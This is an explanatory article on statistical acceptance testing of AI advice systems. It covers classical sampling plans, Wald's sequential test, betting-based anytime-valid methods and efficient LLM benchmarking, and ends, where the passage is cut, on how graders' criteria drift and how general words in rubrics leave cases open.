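# Statistical acceptance testing of AI systems when the criteria for good performance are disputed

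## What does a statistical acceptance test certify?

A statistical acceptance test is a rule for accepting or rejecting a large body of work based on a small part of it. An inspector draws a random sample, marks each item as acceptable or defective, and counts the defects. If the count is at or below a number chosen in advance, the whole body of work passes; otherwise it fails. Because the sample is random, the inspector can calculate, before the inspection, how often the rule will go wrong. Manufacturers have used such tests since the 1920s.

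The same procedure looks attractive for AI systems that give medical or legal advice. Such a system may produce more answers in a day than its buyer's experts could read in a year, so a hospital or regulator would like to grade a few hundred answers and draw a conclusion about the rest. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the factory. But in the factory, everyone concerned accepted a definition of a defect before the inspection began, and the hospital may not have an agreed definition. Whether the guarantee still holds without one depends on what exactly the guarantee is.

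### From telephone equipment to military standards

The method comes from Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) considered a producer who delivers goods in lots, meaning batches made under essentially the same conditions, and a consumer who wants protection against lots with too many defective pieces. The consumer chooses the proportion of defects that makes a lot unsatisfactory and the acceptable risk of passing such a lot. The producer can then calculate which plan meets both requirements with the least inspection on average. In their example, the lots hold 1,000 pieces, the limit is 5% defective, the producer's usual output is 1% defective, and the consumer accepts a risk of 10%. The inspector should examine 130 pieces and pass the lot if no more than 3 are defective. Lots that fail are inspected completely, which brings the average to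 164 pieces inspected per lot.

Acceptance sampling seems to have started before the Second World War and spread because of it. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, date their central concepts to 1924 and describe long use within the telephone company. However, *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards institute NIST, traces the original application to the US military's testing of bullets during the war, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. A Bell Laboratories history, *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), traces the development of the wartime plans into Military Standard 105D. A textbook chapter, *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, groups a later edition of that standard with an American civilian standard, ANSI/ASQC Z1.4, and an international one, ISO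 2859.

### One plan, worked through

Suppose a clinic wants to buy an AI system that answers patients' questions, and will not tolerate a failure rate of 5% or more. The criterion is the standard an answer must meet to count as acceptable, and the failure rate is the share of all relevant cases in which the system's answer does not meet it. The clinic cannot observe this rate directly, so it adopts a sampling plan under which it grades 181 randomly chosen cases and accepts the system if at most 4 answers fail.

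How good is this plan? NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* sets out the formula. For a sample of n cases, c allowed failures and a true failure rate p, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] · pᵈ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c.

Each term is the chance of exactly d failures. If the system's true failure rate is 5%, the chance of no failures in the 181 cases is about 0.01%, of one failure 0.09%, of two 0.42%, of three 1.32% and of four 3.08%. These add up to 4.9%, the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes. A worse system has a smaller chance of passing.

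Computing the same sum for other failure rates gives the operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance that a plan accepts a system against the system's true failure rate. The table lists some points on this curve and on the curve for a smaller plan that allows no failures.

| True failure rate | 181 cases, at most 4 failures | 59 cases, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.8% | 74.4% |
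| 1% | 96.4% | 55.3% |
| 2% | 70.3% | 30.4% |
| 3% | 36.5% | 16.6% |
| 4% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The two possible errors occur at opposite ends of the curve. False acceptance means accepting a system whose failure rate is too high, and Dodge and Romig called the chance of this the consumer's risk. False rejection means rejecting a system that is good enough, and the chance of this is the producer's risk. With 181 cases, the clinic has a 4.9% chance of accepting a system that fails in 5% of cases and a 3.6% chance of rejecting one that fails in 1%. Between these rates, the plan discriminates poorly. A system with a true failure rate of 2% is well within the clinic's limit but fails the test three times in ten, and at about 2.6%, passing and failing are about equally likely.

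The smaller plan requires 59 acceptable answers out of 59. A system that fails in 5% of cases would pass with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 answers the probability would be 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit. Passing therefore supports the claim "the failure rate is under 5%" at 95% confidence. The 181-case plan supports the same claim but takes three times as much grading. However, the smaller plan rejects more good systems. A system that fails once in a hundred cases has only slightly better than an even chance of passing, and a system would need a failure rate below 0.09% to pass 95% of the time. Intermediate plans use 93, 124 and 153 cases and allow one, two and three failures respectively. All these plans accept a system with a 5% failure rate about equally often, but the chance of accepting the 1% system rises from 76% to 87% to 93% across the intermediate plans. The documentation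 of OpenTURNS, an open-source statistics library, lists the same sample sizes for the related task of bounding a quantile.

Dodge and Romig had met this trade-off in the factory. In their 1941 tables they compared plans for lots of 1,000 pieces with a 3% limit, a 10% consumer's risk and a producer whose normal output was 0.45% defective. Inspecting 75 pieces and allowing no defects was the smallest plan, but it sent 28.7% of perfectly ordinary lots to complete inspection, and the average came to 340 pieces per lot. Inspecting 170 and allowing two defects held the average down to 205. A buyer of AI systems pays this cost in a different form, since there is no remainder of the lot to sort by hand. Whoever rejects a good system does without it, or pays for another test. (Sequential tests, which stop as soon as the results suffice, lower the number of cases in another way.)

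### What a pass means

The two percentages in such a claim, the limit on the failure rate and the confidence, are easy to swap. In the summary of *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory handbook for statisticians who advise clients, Collins (2010) states that 29 runs without a failure establish 95% reliability with 90% confidence. By the binomial formula, they establish 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Establishing 95% reliability with 90% confidence takes 45 runs without a failure. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure.

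A 95% confidence level means that a bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95 of every 100 accepted systems are sound. Dodge and Romig remarked in 1929 that a consumer would prefer to hear that only a small proportion of the lots delivered to him are bad, but that nobody can promise this without knowing how many bad lots the producer submits. They therefore promised only that any bad lot submitted would have a small chance of being accepted. Suppose 100 AI systems take the 181-case test, and 90 of them have a failure rate of 5% while the other ten have a rate of 1%. The test passes four or five of the 90 and nine or ten of the ten, so nearly a third of the accepted systems are ones it is meant to reject. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. A developer who enters the same 5% system five times, with fresh cases each time, has a 22% chance of passing at least once.

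A pass is also a poor estimate of quality. NIST stresses this, as did Dodge and Romig, who wrote in 1941 that the number of defects in the sample is used to decide what action to take, not to estimate the quality of the lot. If 4 of the 181 answers fail, the observed failure rate is 2.2%, but the clinic can conclude only that the true rate is below 5%, at the stated confidence.

### Four things to settle beforehand

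All these figures presuppose that somebody has fixed four things: the population of cases, the criterion, the grader and the pass mark.

The population has to be specified first because a random sample must be drawn from one. Dodge and Romig asked that each lot be of homogeneous quality and warned against combining batches made under different conditions. For an advice system, the population is the questions that people will ask it rather than a set of lots, and these questions vary between users. Suppose that a system fails on 1% of questions about adults and 10% of questions about children. Two clinics that see different proportions of children can both test it correctly and get different results. In a clinic where children make up 5% of the cases, the overall failure rate is 1.45% and the system passes the 181-case test 88% of the time. Where they make up 40%, the rate is 4.6% and it passes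 8% of the time.

Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, cite the Epic sepsis model, a commercial system. Independent auditors found a substantial gap between its reported performance and its performance on local patients. Mahmood and colleagues want hospitals to run their own acceptance tests before clinical use, on local reference cases with enough patients from each subgroup, in addition to using the vendor's reference data and tolerance limits. Their subject is mostly imaging, where a later finding can often settle whether the software was right. They point to American mammography rules, under which facilities compare their readings with biopsy results every year. There is no such check on advice about whether to have a biopsy.

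The resulting number depends just as much on the criterion. One criterion might require that a system's advice on medication contain no error. A stricter one might also require the advice to tell the patient when to seek urgent care. If a system fails the first criterion in 1% of cases and the second in 5%, the same plan applied to the same answers accepts the system 96% of the time under the first and 5% of the time under the second.

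The result also depends on the grader, the person or AI model who applies the criterion. Dodge and Romig assumed for their tables that inspection never overlooks a defect. If a grader misses one failure in five, a system with a true failure rate of 5% appears to have a rate of 4%, and its chance of acceptance triples, from 4.9% to 14.7%. If a grader wrongly fails one sound answer in a hundred, a system with a true failure rate of 1% appears to have a rate of 2%, and its chance of false rejection rises from under 4% to about 30%. These fairly modest grading errors have large effects because the failure rates are so small.

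The pass mark, here "at most 4 failures in 181", follows from choosing which failure rate is too high and how often the clinic is prepared to accept a system with that rate. Neither choice comes from statistics. For telephone parts, the tolerable proportion of defects was based on economic considerations, and Dodge and Romig wrote that statistical methods were "aids to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it."

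Once all four are in place, a pass certifies that the system's failure rate over that population, by that criterion as that grader applied it, is below the limit, subject to the stated chance of error. It does not cover other users, a stricter criterion, or a harm that occurs once in ten thousand answers, which a sample of 181 would almost always miss.

### Classical quality statistics on AI products

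Engineers have begun to apply the factory methods to AI products with little change. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step procedure. Developers and business stakeholders first agree on a specification limit, the worst performance they will accept. They then draw a sample that includes each important type of case in its proper proportion. Next they bootstrap the test results, resampling them a thousand times with replacement, to obtain a range of plausible values for the true performance. Finally they compute a capability index, which is the distance from average performance to the limit, divided by the distance from average performance to the end of that range nearer the limit. An index below 1 counts as unacceptable.

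They tried this on two systems that companies already use. One estimates the free space on the decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs, and had to be right on at least 70% of images. It was right on 35 of 42, or 83%, with a bootstrap range from 71% to 93% and an index of 1.12, so it passed narrowly. It would also pass a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, because a system that is right exactly 70% of the time would do at least this well in only 3.8% of samples. But an exact binomial interval at the study's 95% level would begin at about 69%, below the required 70%, and the index would fall below 1. The other system flags fraudulent card payments. It caught 99.1% of frauds against a required 98%, for an index of 1.98.

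More important here, somebody in both cases could say what a correct output was. An expert calculated an acceptable range for every deck photograph by hand, and a card payment is either fraudulent or not. Albertini and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, two of whom had led the projects under test, and all four welcomed the procedure. But one of the two outsiders doubted that the first step would work for "problems that are too abstract," where even the stakeholders may be unable to name a threshold. Four interviews are a small sample, and the doubt was more about the limit than the criterion, but it suggests that the factory model is harder to apply to such problems.

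### Unwritten, vague and disputed criteria

A criterion can fall short of what the test needs in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The criterion may simply not have been written down. A legal aid office that tests an AI adviser may never have considered whether an answer about eviction must mention the deadline for replying to the court. The people who run the office might agree at once if asked. Until someone asks them, each grader decides alone, perhaps differently from one day to the next, and there is no settled failure rate to estimate from the sample. To fix this, somebody has to think through the cases and write a rubric, a list of criteria with points or pass/fail marks that graders apply.

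A criterion may also be written in words that leave too much open, such as "The answer is clear and appropriate." Dodge and Romig recognised this problem because their tables covered finish and colour as well as measurable dimensions. They allowed inspectors to judge by "accepted standards of good workmanship" or by comparison with a standard sample, a real piece of acceptable quality. A standard sample works because people already share a sense of good work and only lack the words for it. Example answers can do the same for graders of AI advice, and graders who disagree over a vague phrase will often agree after discussing a few cases.

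A criterion is disputed when competent experts disagree about it for reasons, rather than by mistake. Suppose a parent asks about a child's ear infection. One doctor thinks a good answer recommends antibiotics immediately, and another thinks it recommends waiting two days to see whether the infection clears. Each can state their criterion exactly and apply it without error, so a longer rubric or more careful grading won't bring them to agree. If anything, precise wording makes the disagreement clearer. It can be hard to tell at first whether graders disagree because the wording is loose or because their views differ. The surest sign of a real difference is that they still disagree after settling the wording.

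The 181-case plan shows why this last case is the awkward one. Suppose half of a panel holds a criterion by which the system fails in 1% of cases, and the other half holds one by which it fails in 5%. The system then has two well-defined failure rates. If the organisers give each answer to a panel member chosen at random, the sample behaves as though the rate were 3%, which is true by neither criterion, and the plan accepts the system 37% of the time. The first half of the panel, grading alone, would almost certainly have accepted it, and the second half would have rejected it.

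## How do sequential tests work, and how many cases do they save?

Suppose everyone at the clinic agrees on the criterion, and the remaining worry is how long grading takes. At ten minutes an answer, 181 answers take a doctor about thirty hours. A sequential test can save much of that time, because the doctor grades the answers one at a time and stops once the outcome is clear. But a clinic that takes a plan designed for a fixed number of answers and stops early when the results look good will accept bad systems more often than it intended.

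### Why stopping early goes wrong

Suppose a tester applies the clinic's five fixed plans in turn to a single growing sample, from 59 cases with no failures up to 181 with at most four, and accepts the system as soon as it satisfies any of them. A system with a 5% failure rate is accepted at 59 cases 4.8% of the time. If it has failed once by then, it is still accepted under the 93-case plan if the next 34 answers are all acceptable, which adds 2.6 percentage points. The three later plans add 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1 points. In total, the tester accepts this system 11.7% of the time, more than twice the intended rate.

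Each of the five plans is sound when used alone, but using all five gives the system five chances of a lucky run, and one is enough to pass. Checking after every answer gives the same 11.7%, because the permitted number of failures goes up only at those five sizes. Continuing past 181 answers raises that figure, and a tester who never stops will eventually accept any system with a 5% failure rate.

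Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, measured the same effect by simulating a comparison of two equally good systems. The simulated tester computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each batch of results and stopped once the whole interval favoured the first system. The tester wrongly declared the first system better in 16.38% of 10,000 runs, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single inspection planned in advance.

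### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on industrial quality control during the Second World War, published the classic sequential test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester names two failure rates, one good and one unacceptable, and a tolerable chance of error for each. Wald explained in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) that the investigator chooses these risks. For example, a tester might set 1% as good, 5% as unacceptable, and a 5% chance of each error.

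After each answer, the tester works out how many times more probable the results so far are for a 1% system than for a 5% system. A clean answer, meaning one that meets the criterion, has probability 0.99 under the first rate and 0.95 under the second, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042. A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. After n cases with d failures the ratio is

R = (0.99/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵈ · (0.01/0.05)ᵈ,

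and its natural logarithm, which is easier to follow because it adds instead of multiplying, is

ln R = 0.0412 · (n − d) − 1.609 · d.

A single failure therefore cancels 39 clean answers.

To find the stopping points, suppose that the tester accepts whenever R reaches some number A. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is then at least A times as probable for the good system as for the bad one. Adding up all these sequences gives

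P(accept | 1%) ≥ A · P(accept | 5%).

The clinic wants the first probability to be 95% and the second 5%, which suggests A = 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same argument in reverse suggests rejecting when R falls to 1/19. On the natural log scale, the tester accepts at +2.94, rejects at −2.94, and otherwise grades another answer. The table gives the resulting case counts.

| Failures so far | Accept on reaching case | Reject if the latest failure came by case |
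|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |
| 5 | 272 | 128 |

A system with a true failure rate of 1% passes at case 72 in 48% of tests, at case 112 in another 24% and at case 152 in another 12%. Wald's approximation estimates the average number of cases by dividing the average final value of the log-likelihood ratio by its average rise per case. For this system, the average rise is 0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609 = 0.0247. The log-likelihood ratio finishes at +2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in 5%, so its average final value is +2.65. The average test therefore takes 2.65/0.0247, or about 107 cases.

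The true average is slightly higher because Wald's approximation assumes that the logarithm stops exactly on a boundary, whereas a failure moves it by 1.61 and usually carries it well past the lower one. Counting the possible sequences exactly gives an average of 113 cases for a good system, with a false acceptance rate of just under 5% and a false rejection rate of 2.9%. The fixed plan has nearly the same error rates (4.9% and 3.6%) but uses 181 cases, so the sequential test saves nearly two-fifths of the grading. For a system with a 5% failure rate, the sequential test takes just under 80 cases on average. A fixed plan that stops at the fifth failure is the fair comparison here, and it takes just under 100.

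Wald and Wolfowitz proved that among all tests with error chances at least as small, Wald's needs the fewest cases on average, both for the good system and for the bad one. But the theorem covers only the two failure rates that the tester named. If a system's true rate is 2.5%, effectively midway between them, the logarithm has no tendency to move in either direction. The test then takes nearly 160 cases on average and is about equally likely to pass or fail the system. The test also has no maximum length. About 13% of tests on a 1% system run past case 181, and a clinic that has planned for 113 answers should know this before it starts.

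### Betting against the system

Wald's calculation assumes that the tester continues until the ratio reaches a boundary. In practice, a clinic may run out of money, pause for a month, or ask for fifty more cases because the result was nearly good enough. Statisticians now handle this with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that are unlikely ever to grow large if the system is unacceptable. They are easiest to understand as bets.

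Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, answer by answer, against the claim that the system fails in 5% of cases or more. A clean answer multiplies the gambler's money by 0.99/0.95 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2, exactly as in Wald's ratio. If the true failure rate is p, the average multiplier for one bet is

(1 − p) · 0.99/0.95 + p · 0.2.

At p = 5%, the gambler's fortune is multiplied by exactly 1 on average each round, so the game is fair. At 10% the average multiplier is 0.958, so the gambler loses on average. The gambler has no advantage at any rate of 5% or more, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim that the rate is at least 5%.

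If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning the original dollar into $20, however long the game lasts. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. No bet is favourable, so the gambler's average final fortune can't exceed $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than one in twenty, the average would be more than $1. This result is called Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville. The clinic can use it by accepting the system when the fortune reaches $20.

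A run of 72 clean answers turns the dollar into $19.48, and the 73rd takes it to $20.30, so the rule needs one more clean case than Wald's test. In return, the guarantee is anytime-valid: the 5% limit on false acceptance holds however often the clinic checks the results and whenever it stops. A clinic that has reached $8 when its budget runs out has not accepted the system, but it may later resume from $8 with new cases. It may not abandon a losing run and start again with a new dollar, because repeated attempts weaken this guarantee just as they weaken a fixed plan's.

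With no lower boundary, the rule never rejects a system with a 1% failure rate. If the clinic keeps grading, the gambler's fortune is certain to reach $20, after 122 cases on average. A 2% system is also well inside the limit, but it takes 366 cases on average because the gambler has bet as though the rate were 1% and loses too much on each failure. Betting as though the rate were 2% would cut that average to about 248 but raise the average for the 1% system to 139. The choice between these bets affects only the speed, since the 5% guarantee holds for both. The most aggressive choice is to bet as though the system never fails. The fortune then passes $20 after 59 clean answers and drops to zero at the first failure, which is the 59-case plan from the previous section.

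*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) builds an approval procedure on this principle. In its model, a drug developer runs trials in stages, and a regulator multiplies together the evidence from each stage. The regulator approves the drug once the result reaches 1/κ, where κ is the chance of a wrong approval that the regulator will tolerate. The paper's formula amounts to a slightly cautious bet. In the clinic's example, with a minimum standard of 95% acceptable answers and κ at 5%, it bets on a failure rate of about 1.9% and would need 94 clean answers.

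An acceptance test has to limit how often it accepts a bad system, and that depends on the stopping rule even when the analysis is Bayesian. *Knowing When to Stop*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian evaluation of language models, relies on a principle that would make the machinery of sequential testing unnecessary. Under this principle, a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior (the opinion held beforehand), so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. The principle is attractive for the paper's main purpose, which is to describe a model's performance to a chosen precision, but it doesn't limit wrong acceptances. Suppose the clinic begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and accepts once it is 95% sure that the rate is below 5%. It will accept after 58 clean answers, or after 92 answers with one failure, and will continue to accept one case earlier than each of the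 five fixed plans. If the system's true failure rate is 5%, the clinic has a 12.2% chance of accepting it by case 180.

The Bayesian's 95% is correct on average over systems drawn from the prior, few of which lie right at the limit. But a regulator may face a developer whose system does lie at the limit, and it wants to know how often that system would be accepted. It can learn this only from a cap on false acceptance.

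### Planned looks in clinical trials

Medical trials raise a similar problem of repeated looks, because a committee reviews the data at a handful of meetings and may stop the trial if one treatment is plainly better. Group-sequential designs, which Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, fix the number of looks beforehand and require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at the intended level. Hait notes that these designs calibrate the monitoring rule instead of repeating a fixed-sample test.

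The two designs distribute the error differently. With five equally spaced looks and a total error of 5%, Pocock's design requires a p-value below about 1.6% at every look. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments are equally good.) O'Brien and Fleming's design requires a p-value below about 0.0005% at the first look, which hardly any trial will achieve, but relaxes the threshold to about 4.1% at the last. A trial that runs its full course under their design therefore faces a final threshold only slightly stricter than the 5% it would face without early looks.

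A group-sequential design would be a reasonable choice for a hospital that grades answers in five scheduled rounds, and unlike Wald's test it has a maximum size. But its error rate is calibrated only for the planned looks at the data and the planned total. If the result narrowly misses the threshold at the fifth look and the hospital grades another hundred answers, the stated error rate no longer applies. Later variants allow the dates of the looks to move, but they still divide a fixed error allowance over a trial of planned size. An e-process needs no schedule, but it usually needs somewhat more cases than a well-planned group-sequential trial.

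### Measured savings on language models

Most recent work on sequential evaluation concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which developers compare language models. The largest savings in this literature come from better choice of questions rather than from early stopping. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used the graded answers of about 4,400 published models to some 21,500 questions. Their method learns from the older half of the models which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, and is tested on the newer half. It predicts the chance that a new model will get each question right, then favours questions whose outcome is uncertain and questions that reveal most about the new model.

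A sample chosen this way is unrepresentative, so the method corrects for this. At each step, it takes the average predicted score over all questions and adds the difference between the actual and predicted results on the chosen question, divided by both the chance of choosing that question and the total number of questions. This makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor, though good predictions are needed to make it precise.

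With a complete history, the gain over random sampling was four- to fivefold. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 questions, 1,500 chosen questions gave as narrow a confidence interval as about 7,500 random ones. The gain over the strongest rival method was 1.8- to 2.4-fold, even though Wu and colleagues had picked that rival's best settings after seeing the results. The gain shrinks quickly when the history is less complete. When they borrowed information from a different benchmark, the gain over random sampling was at most 1.32-fold, and with no information at all they expect none. A clinic testing advice on its own patients' questions for the first time would see a gain near the low end of this range.

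This method also does not permit early stopping, because the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. Its 95% coverage is approximate, and becomes more accurate as that number grows. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tried to remove the restriction in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They have a separate gambler bet against each possible value of the model's accuracy. The values whose gamblers have not yet reached $20 form the range of accuracies not yet ruled out, and the evaluator may stop when this range is narrow enough.

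Hsu and Shekhar tested the idea on 500 questions with simulated models, some resembling the historical ones and others quite different, and stopped when the range was between 5 and 15 percentage points wide. No rule for choosing questions was best in every case, but choosing at random, the simplest rule, was always competitive and sometimes beat the elaborate ones. They attribute this partly to the correction for unequal chances of selection. A question with a small chance of selection gets a large weight when it is chosen, so the gambler has to keep every bet small to avoid going broke in that round. The results are preliminary, with few repetitions for each kind of model. The program also tracks only a grid of possible accuracies, a shortcut that they acknowledge does not in general preserve the guarantee.

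The number of separate claims an evaluator wants to make can matter more than the sampling method. Hait replayed published results of two language models on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, to see how many questions it took to establish which model was better. One design kept a valid interval for every subject and combined the 57 intervals into an overall verdict. Even with the best choice of questions, it needed a median of between 23,985 and 30,385 questions, depending on how the subjects were weighted. The other design, which sampled subjects in proportion to their weights and kept one interval for the overall difference, needed 305.

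That is a saving of about 99%, but it should not be taken as typical. The models were far apart, at about 80% and 70% correct, and Hait deliberately chose the 57-interval design as a conservative comparison. Hait also points to sharper ways of combining subjects that the replay did not include. With the clinic's 1% and 5% rates, an overall verdict needs at least 73 clean answers. If the clinic wants to report on four groups of patients separately, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing any of them, each group's gambler must reach $80. That takes at least 107 clean answers per group, or 428 in all. If the clinic will accept the system only when all four groups pass, each gambler needs to reach only $20, and the minimum total falls to 292.

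A sequential test does not always save cases. In one of Hait's simulations, the true difference between two systems was 7.3 points. A fixed one-sided test would need 403 paired questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, if the tester already knew how variable the results were. The pooled anytime-valid test stopped after a median of 965. Hait warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because the sequential test gives a stronger guarantee and the variability has to be estimated as results come in. The clinic is in a better position because its results are pass or fail and it has named the two rates it wants to tell apart.

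*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that savings generally depend on difficulty, and that telling two close models apart may take almost the whole benchmark. Similarly, in acceptance testing, the 2.5% system uses most of the 181 cases and the clinic learns little. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the repeated checks take some computation, though often less than the evaluation they save. This computation hardly matters when doctors do the grading.

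### A mark for each answer as it arrives

All of these methods use the mark on one answer to decide what to do next. Wald's test uses it to decide whether to stop, and the method of Wu and colleagues uses it to choose the next question. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer at once, but a doctor has to read medical advice and reach a verdict. If the clinic sends out answers for marking in batches of 50, a system that would have passed at case 73 passes at case 100. If it sends out all 181 together, sequential testing saves no cases.

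Delay only makes the test less efficient. The methods also assume that marks are final. Suppose that the gambler's fortune reaches $20.30 after 73 clean answers and the clinic accepts the system. A week later, after seeing more answers of the same kind, the doctor decides that one of the 73 should have failed. With the corrected marks, the fortune is $3.90, and the system would have needed another 40 clean answers to pass.

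## Why can the criteria for good advice not be settled before testing?

The doctor who went back and changed a mark seems to have made an avoidable mistake. If the clinic had decided beforehand what a good answer must contain, she could have applied that decision to all 73 answers, which is roughly how Dodge and Romig's inspectors worked. But four obstacles make it hard to settle the criteria for good advice beforehand, and better preparation removes only some of them.

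### Graders find their criteria by grading

Suppose a housing lawyer writes a rubric for answers about eviction. An answer must give the deadline for replying to the court, explain how to reply, and say where to find free help. The tenth answer she grades does all this, but it also tells the tenant to stop paying rent until the landlord mends the boiler, which could strengthen the landlord's case. She fails it and adds a criterion against such advice. She would have agreed with that criterion at the start, but she didn't think of it until she read this answer.

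Grading can also change how someone interprets an existing criterion. A doctor grading answers about headaches may begin by requiring each one to list the warning signs of a serious condition. After reading several answers that list twenty signs each, he may decide that a list only counts if a worried patient could use it.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this effect criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading helps them work out their criteria. The researchers built a program that helps developers write automatic checks on a language model's output, then watched nine people with experience of building products with language models use it for up to 40 minutes each. The task was simple and did not involve advice. A model had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence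 about each name. Participants marked its outputs good or bad and chose criteria for them.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most names. Participants also disagreed about the instruction not to extract hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract Nike without the hash sign. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with earlier marks.

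One short session with nine volunteers cannot show how common drift is. But the volunteers had a narrow task and written instructions, and good medical or legal advice is unlikely to be easier to define.

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant read a request, such as one for help with losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three responses by language models and revised their list. The experts wrote about as many criteria after reading the responses as before. The dietitians had already listed some diets that a response should not recommend, but one added the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading a response that suggested them. The dietitians wrote no criteria about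 whether a response was easy to understand before reading the responses, and an average of 4.2 afterwards.

Some of these changes look like learning, but others may be a reaction to the responses participants were shown. After reading neatly laid-out responses, for instance, a dietitian added that an answer should include a bulleted list of foods. Experts, lay people and language models all drifted towards criteria that described features of the responses in front of them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the drift is genuine and how much is overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit these responses too closely to be useful for others. They did not test whether the revised criteria led to better grading. The distinction matters for an acceptance test because a grader who revises a criterion after noticing a dangerous diet has improved it, but one who relaxes "all" to "most"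 because the system often falls short has let the system's performance lower the standard used to test it.

There is also evidence that criteria can settle quickly. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, observed eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation using Attune, a program that scores documents. It compares documents in pairs and drafts criteria from the reasons it gives for preferring one to another. When they first checked its list of criteria, five experts added one or two and five deleted one to three, but they rarely returned to the list afterwards.

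However, the program had drawn the criteria from the same documents that the experts were scoring, which meant that much of the discovery had already happened. The experts also kept adjusting how the criteria combined into a score. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children, and remarked that altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A participant scoring leases deleted a criterion about broad indemnity clauses, partly because it applied to only one lease. That was reasonable for this set, but such clauses might be common in another.

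*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains why an author may not find the gaps in a rubric by rereading it. In its hypothetical example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both pass a rubric that checks only the totals, although only the first will update when the data change. Comparing the two attempts reveals the omission.

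Their program has AI models attempt a task to find such gaps, then repairs the rubric. With one attempt per task, it accepted 244 of 302 rubrics without repair. On a subset of 259 tasks, they also checked the rubrics against attempts from three families of models. The program then repaired 29 rubrics, and the single attempt had revealed no fault in 20 of these. AI reviewers examined 19 of the 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 harmful. No people graded anything in this study, and spreadsheets have more definite right answers than advice does. Still, the results suggest that a clinic that pilots its rubric on one system's answers may miss faults that another system's answers would expose.

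### Open edges and contested concepts

A grader with a complete list of criteria still has to apply the words in it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general terms their open texture. He thought it unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in unforeseen cases. Nobody has to choose between the children's fun and the quiet of the park until somebody brings a toy car.

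The rubrics for medical answers contain many such words. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical AI evaluation, used as a baseline a general rubric of twelve criteria, one of which requires recommendations to align with "the appropriate medical guidelines." Doctors may easily agree on the appropriate guideline for an otherwise healthy adult with diabetes, but a frail 88-year-old with diabetes and heart failure may fall under several guidelines that recommend different things. In law, a criterion might require an answer to state the current law. An answer that relies on a repealed statute clearly fails. It is less clear whether an answer fails for omitting a statute that parliament has passed but that takes effect next month.

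The clinic can settle each of these cases by adding a sentence to the rubric, but that sentence will also contain general words. Graders don't always want more detail, either. Szymanski and colleagues found that some participants deliberately left criteria broad to mark points that people should discuss.

People disagree about the central cases of some concepts, as well as the borderline ones. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described such concepts in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), and his examples include art, democracy and social justice. People usually mean it as praise when they call something a democracy, and democracy has several parts, such as elections, equality and participation. People rank these parts differently and so use the word differently. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and each can offer respectable arguments for its own use. Gallie held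 that such disputes are genuine even though argument does not end them.

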